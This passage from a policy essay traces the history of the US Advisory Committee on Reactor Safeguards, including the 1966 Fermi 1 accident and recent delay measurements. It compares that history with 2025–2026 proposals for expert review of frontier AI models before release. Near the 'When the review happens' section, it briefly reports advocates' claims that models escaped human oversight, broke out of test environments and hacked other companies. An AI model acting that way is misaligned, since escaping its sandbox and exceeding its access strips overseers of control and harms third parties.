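Congress had acted well before the courts finished. Anderson wanted the committee's reports made public, but the AEC was unwilling. The nuclear industry needed the government to cover accident damage beyond what private insurers would pay. In a study, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst accident it considered could kill as many as 3,400 people and cause about $7 billion in property damage, though it described these figures as rough approximations. General Electric told the Joint Committee that it would stop work on the Dresden plant without a law providing this coverage. Anderson attached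 his changes to the insurance bill, which became the Price-Anderson Act. The AEC disliked the changes but supported the bill because it wanted the insurance.

The U.S. Congress' *Pub. Law 85-256* (1957) created the ACRS by statute, in sections that took effect on 2 September. The AEC would appoint up to fifteen members for four-year terms, and the members would choose their own chairman. The committee had to review each application for a power reactor or a testing facility. Its report then went into the application's record, where anyone could read all of it but the classified parts. The AEC also had to hold a public hearing on each of these applications.

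The committee's role was still to "advise the Commission with regard to the hazards". None of these sections obliged the AEC to follow the advice or to explain why it had not. The AEC could still have approved Lagoona Beach under the new law, but only after a hearing and with the committee's letter in the public record. In 1962 Congress relaxed the duty to review, so that the committee gave its opinion on amendments to existing permits and licenses only when the AEC thought it advisable.

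The AEC's fear that publication would make the committee less candid was reasonable, and most of the committee's members had opposed routine publication. But the committee could still be blunt in public. In 1959 it reviewed a reactor at Piqua, Ohio, cooled by an organic liquid. According to Bowen and colleagues, it refused to call the project free of undue hazard without a more substantial containment, and the applicant agreed to provide one. This is only one case, and readers can't tell from a published report what its writers chose to leave out.

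### The accident of October 1966

The AEC eventually licensed Fermi 1 to operate, and on 5 October 1966 part of its fuel melted. A zirconium plate at the bottom of the reactor vessel had come loose and blocked the flow of sodium to some of the fuel. Two fuel assemblies were damaged before the operators shut the reactor down. According to the NRC, there was no abnormal release of radioactivity to the environment. Douglas, dissenting again in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Morningside Renewal Council, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1974), wrote that the reactor had never returned to regular operation and that its owners were dismantling it.

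The accident supports Brooks's argument about surprises better than it supports the committee's technical worries. The chain reaction did not run away as it had in EBR-I, and the melted fuel did not form a new critical mass. The cause, a loose plate, was much closer to the kind of trivial detail Brooks had in mind. But a prototype would have revealed the fault only if it had the same plate and that plate had also come loose.

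The AEC could also claim some support from the outcome, because its staff had expected the containment to protect the public. But the accident was a weak test of the containment, because it did far less damage than the accidents the committee had worried about would have done. The committee had warned only that nobody knew enough to be sure the reactor would not hurt anyone, and an accident from an unforeseen cause is consistent with that warning.

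### The committee today

The ACRS now advises the NRC, and the duties Congress gave it in 1957 still largely apply. Its defenders and critics disagree about whether its reviews are worth the delay. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's association, calls them lengthy and often redundant because the NRC's staff has already examined the same reactor.

Bowen and colleagues at Columbia University measured the delay in April 2026. One of them is Richard Meserve, the former NRC chairman who has praised the committee's candor. They compared the time between the staff's nearly final safety evaluation and the committee's report with the total time from the NRC's acceptance of an application to its approval. An early site permit approves a location, and a combined license allows a company to build and operate a reactor. Hermes and Hermes 2 are Kairos Power's test reactor projects, and their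 totals are calculated from the shares given in the study.

| Approval | Total time (months) | Time to ACRS report (months) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early site permits (average of 6) | 45 | 2.4 | 5.3% |
| Combined licenses (average of 8) | 85 | 2.5 | 2.9% |
| Hermes construction permit | about 24 | 3.1 | 12.7% |
| Hermes 2 construction permit | about 14 | 1.4 | 9.8% |

By this measure, the committee thus accounts for only a small part of the time that licensing takes. The measure probably understates the burden of review, because it leaves out the hours that applicants and NRC staff spend preparing for meetings, and the committee held as many as 22 subcommittee meetings on a single combined license. It also covers only projects that won approval, so it cannot show whether the prospect of review discouraged others. The committee asked for a change in only one early site permit,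 for Grand Gulf in Mississippi, where it wanted a fuller account of the danger from explosions on passing river traffic. The review and the response to it took 16 to 24 percent of the total time.

The direct cost is modest. The committee spent $5.4 million in the 2023 fiscal year. Its budgets in four recent years work out to between $183,000 and $245,000 per report, but some reports take far more work than others. The committee held 40 meetings on NuScale's small reactor between 2016 and 2020 and wrote 27 reports on it.

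The value of the committee's advice is harder to judge, because nobody has estimated how many accidents it has prevented, but the advice has influenced designs and rules. In 1964 the committee's concern that a control rod might shoot out of the core led to design changes in large water-cooled reactors. Two years later it complained that emergency planning had received too little attention, and regulators eventually set minimum requirements. NuScale changed its later design to address risks the committee had identified. For 2023, the committee reported that the NRC had accepted about 85 percent of its recommendations in full and the rest in part.

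Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, goes further than most of the critics. According to Bowen and colleagues, the order tells the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to "the minimum necessary to fulfill ACRS's statutory obligations". It also limits permit and license reviews to issues that are truly novel and noteworthy, without specifying who decides which issues qualify. The committee must still do the work the 1957 law requires, because the president cannot repeal a statute by order.

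The statutory minimum does not include the committee's review of license renewals, which let old reactors run for another twenty years. An NRC regulation requires that review. In the summer of 2025 the NRC exempted two plants from it, Perry in Ohio and Clinton in Illinois, citing the order. Bowen and colleagues agree that routine renewals seldom need the committee, but they object to an agency exempting itself from its own rules.

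Bowen and colleagues would let the committee decline to review designs it has already examined, which would require a change in the law. Several recent proposals would instead let the NRC's commissioners choose what the committee reviews. Bowen and colleagues oppose this because the commissioners would probably rely on staff who might prefer to avoid scrutiny, and because the White House has put pressure on the commissioners. Trump dismissed one commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in 2025 without giving cause.

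## Proposals for expert review of AI models before release

The NRC is also a model for regulating AI in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, where the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) cites it alongside the Environmental Protection Agency in calling for a new federal agency. He mainly borrows the NRC's structure. He wants about five commissioners, because a group deliberates more than a single head, and would prefer them to be independent of the president. He doubts that Congress can still guarantee that independence, since the Supreme Court has largely rejected independent agencies. The president could instead promise publicly not to dismiss commissioners without cause. Nobody could enforce that promise, and Hanson's dismissal from the NRC suggests that the commissioners' independence might depend heavily on it.

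The agency Sunstein proposes could investigate companies, require reports, write rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders. He says only that it is "not clear" whether the agency should license AI models, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. He doesn't mention the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards or propose a similar panel of outside experts.

### The other proposals

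In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. A board of independent technical experts would review frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit each model up to thirty days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to release a model in the United States. That month the Trump administration was considering a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog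 to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

By then the government was already conducting a kind of pre-release review, in which people outside the developer assess a model's hazards before it becomes available. Executive Order 14409 had set up a voluntary framework for such reviews. In June, US export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, until the administration cleared a broad launch in July. Both companies objected that the government's demands were excessive for the safety problems it had found. The Center for American Progress argues that the July clearance made government approval an established practice.

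Congress has considered approval before release since at least 2025. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have put an evaluation program in the Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's laboratories. It would have barred developers from deploying an advanced system until they complied with the program's requirements, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025).

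*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Independent verification organizations would do the testing.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act also relies on independent verification organizations, but sets no binding federal safety standards.
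- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make models meet standards that the government sets.

The July version of Rep. Trahan's bill, described in her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), would have overridden some state laws on frontier AI. She has revised the bill since the summer, and it now leaves stronger state laws in place.

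### When the review happens

The AEC reviewed a reactor before construction and again before it could operate. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent of construction is training, in which the developer runs huge amounts of data through the model to form its abilities. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the three bills would make a developer get approval before training starts. The SAFE AI Act comes closest, because it would let the Commerce Department's AI testing center require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs used to develop a model.

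It makes sense to review models later than reactors, because designers could calculate a reactor's power and stock of fission products from the drawings, but nobody can test what a model can do until it exists. The disadvantage is that the developer has already spent a lot of money by then, which creates the momentum toward approval that Justice Douglas described in the Fermi case.

Review just before public release also leaves a gap that reactor review did not. A finished reactor is harmless without fuel, so the AEC could let a company build one and still prevent the hazard by withholding the fuel. A model may be dangerous as soon as it is trained, because its developer can use it internally and a thief can copy it. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI and other advocacy groups asked for models to be examined before both internal and external deployment (ARI, 2026). The letter cited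 incidents in which models had escaped human oversight. Rep. Sara Jacobs likewise said that companies' models had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would require testing before internal use, while MONITOR's approval requirement applies to release.

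Thirty days is short by nuclear standards. The ACRS's reports on combined licenses took about two and a half months, and the NRC's staff had nearly finished its own evaluation by then. Hassabis's reviewers would have to complete the whole review in less than half that time. The models they approve would also keep changing, and the Council on Foreign Relations warns that one-time certification fails for systems that change between measurements. The July version of FRONTIER addresses this by requiring the largest developers to undergo continuing assessment.

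### Computation in place of power

Most current rules for frontier AI use a compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26. The July version of FRONTIER used the same figure and counted later substantial modifications as well as the original training run. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* also gives 10^26 as the threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

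The committee's 1948 formula gave a distance that grew smoothly with a reactor's power, whereas a compute threshold only determines which developers have duties. A model trained with 100 times the threshold computation has the same legal status as one just above it, unless the law adds further tiers.

In July, FRONTIER added tiers based on a developer's revenue and AI spending. A developer had to hire an outside verifier only if it had gross revenues above $5 billion and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. A company with lower revenues could train an equally dangerous model without hiring one, although the government's emergency powers would still apply.

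Power was a good measure of a reactor's hazard because the stock of fission products grew with it. Computation is a looser guide to what a model can do, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 8 × 10^26 operations today could be matched in three years with 10^26, and a rule covering only models above 10^26 would miss the newer one. The July version of FRONTIER let the regulator raise the threshold, and its summary mentions no power to lower it. Raising the threshold would spare developers whose models had become ordinary, but it would not catch dangerous models that took less computation to train.

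A rule based on training computation alone also cannot distinguish between versions of a model that have different safeguards. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it announced as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Their training computation is therefore the same, but Fable has much stronger protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

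A threshold is still useful for deciding who must submit to review, since developers can estimate before training whether a model will cross it and inspectors can check this against the developers' records. But it is a poor basis for the review's conclusions. The reactor committee kept the two questions separate in practice by reviewing each design as well as applying its formula.

### Restricted access in place of distance

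Anyone can use Fable 5.2, but Anthropic limits Mythos 5.2, the more hazardous version, to organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research that apply for it. This resembles the exclusion distance around a reactor because it keeps most people away from the hazard, but Anthropic chose the restriction and could loosen it. In June, the government imposed a similar restriction through export controls that blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, and the company responded by temporarily disabling the models altogether.

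Critics of the nuclear analogy can fairly object that software, unlike a reactor, isn't tied to one place. Distance weakened a radioactive cloud, but a stolen copy of a model works as well as the original anywhere with enough computing hardware. Restricting access to a model is therefore more like containing a reactor than building it far from people. It protects the public as long as the company's security, safeguards and vetting of users all work, but if they fail, there is no equivalent of the empty land around a reactor to limit the damage.

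One argument for early review is that it is more valuable for models that users can download, because nobody can recall the copies. Operators could shut down a reactor that turned out to be dangerous, and a developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, as Anthropic did in June. For downloadable models, review before release is the last point at which reviewers could prevent harm.

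The reply doesn't help with models from abroad. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivaled more expensive American systems. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, blamed this on America "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. An unsafe reactor abroad would usually have harmed people nearby first, whereas people anywhere can use or misuse a foreign model. An American review can therefore reduce the danger only from American models, and its benefit shrinks as foreign developers catch up.

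Expert review before release can make AI models harder to isolate. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that a body with early access to every leading company's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Placing reviewers inside each company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, might avoid gathering all the models in one place.

### Advice or veto

The reactor committee never had the power to stop a reactor. Most of the AI proposals would give someone the power to block a model's release, but seldom the outside experts.

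| Body or proposal | Who reviews | When | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safeguard Committee, 1947–1953 | Outside experts advising the AEC | Before construction and before operation | Internal advice |
| ACRS under the 1957 law | Outside experts appointed by the AEC | On each application for a power or testing reactor | Published advice |
| Sunstein's commission | About five commissioners | Not specified | Rules, penalties and emergency orders; licensing left open |
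| Hassabis's standards body | Board of independent technical experts | Up to 30 days before release | Voluntary at first, later a condition of US release |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Department of Energy program | Before deployment | No deployment until the developer complies |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Verifiers licensed by the government and hired by the developer | Continuously | Verifier warns; Commerce secretary can suspend the model |
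| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Before release | Government approval required |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Before internal or external use | Commerce secretary can block release |

FRONTIER's arrangement in July was the closest to the committee's. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk had to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary decided whether to suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The bill defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident had to involve help with weapons, certain crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or escape from control.

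The bill reversed the old practice in two respects, though. Teller's committee put the burden of proof on the designers, whereas under FRONTIER the secretary had to justify an emergency order if a developer challenged it. A provisional order also expired after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. These rules protect companies from arbitrary orders, but a model stays in use when nobody knows enough about it to prove a danger. The AEC's advisers likewise knew too little about Fermi 1 in 1956 to prove it dangerous.

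The other reversal concerns who weighs risks against benefits. The AEC's commissioners kept that judgment for themselves, and Harvey Brooks thought they were right to. FRONTIER directed its verifiers to assess whether, given the developer's precautions, a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. An engineer can estimate whether a safeguard will hold, but how much danger the public should accept in return for a useful product is a political question. A private firm hired by the developer is badly placed to answer it.

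MONITOR and the SAFE AI Act would give the government more power, but how well a veto works depends on the official who holds it. The existing testing center in the Commerce Department is small and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that the center's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. An official under such pressure could approve a dangerous model or block a harmless one, and outsiders would struggle to tell which had happened.

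Publication would help them tell, as it did for reactors after 1957. So far the government has become less open. The testing center has stopped publishing its research. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. In the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), five Democratic senators complained that the standards for judging a model's risk to national security were opaque. FRONTIER would have required the largest spenders to publish an annual audit of their compliance, with redactions. Some secrecy is justified, since a report on how a model helps make weapons could be dangerous. The 1957 law dealt with this problem by requiring publication of everything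 except classified material.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

The committee could calculate the most radioactivity an accident could release, because it knew how much the reactor held. AI reviewers have no comparable upper limit on harm, and the Council on Foreign Relations says that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Models become too capable for the standard tests to measure, and test results often come without any statement of their uncertainty.

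This is probably the strongest objection, but it exaggerates how much the nuclear experts knew. They were largely guessing how much of that radioactivity would escape. AI reviewers also have one advantage, since they can test a finished model on thousands of dangerous tasks in a closed setting, whereas nobody could melt down a full-sized reactor near a city to study the effects. However, these tests can reveal dangerous behavior but can't rule it out, because the reviewers may have chosen the wrong tasks. If they miss something, they also can't rely on a physical limit to the damage.

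A second difficulty is that most people qualified to review frontier models work for the companies that make them. The nuclear experts had the same problem, as Wigner's and Teller's double roles in the high-flux review showed. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a new field.

An easier problem to avoid is developers choosing and paying their own reviewers. The reactor committee worked for the Atomic Energy Commission. AI companies' safety claims still rest on their own tests or on outside testers they select, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). The paper proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. Two of the newer plans would still rely on companies' money. Hassabis wants industry to fund his proposed standards body, and a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors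 by 31 December.

The Council on Foreign Relations compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which charged the companies whose securities they rated. It proposes using only money from outside the industry to write the standards, and letting companies pay for shared testing equipment. This seems sensible, though somebody would still have to pay the evaluators enough to keep them from joining the companies.

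Opponents of licensing also blame nuclear regulation for stopping the construction of reactors, and fear the same for AI. The evidence on the ACRS gives them little support, since its reports took only a small share of licensing time. Their complaint fits the rest of the licensing process better, so it counts more against an agency like the NRC than against a committee like Teller's.

Even a short review would set an AI company back more than it did a utility. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 about five months after the controls on Fable 5, and a review as long as the ACRS's would have taken half that time. Yet the complaint AI executives made in July was about the improvised way the government had been slowing releases. Jamestown officials made much the same complaint about the AEC in 1959.
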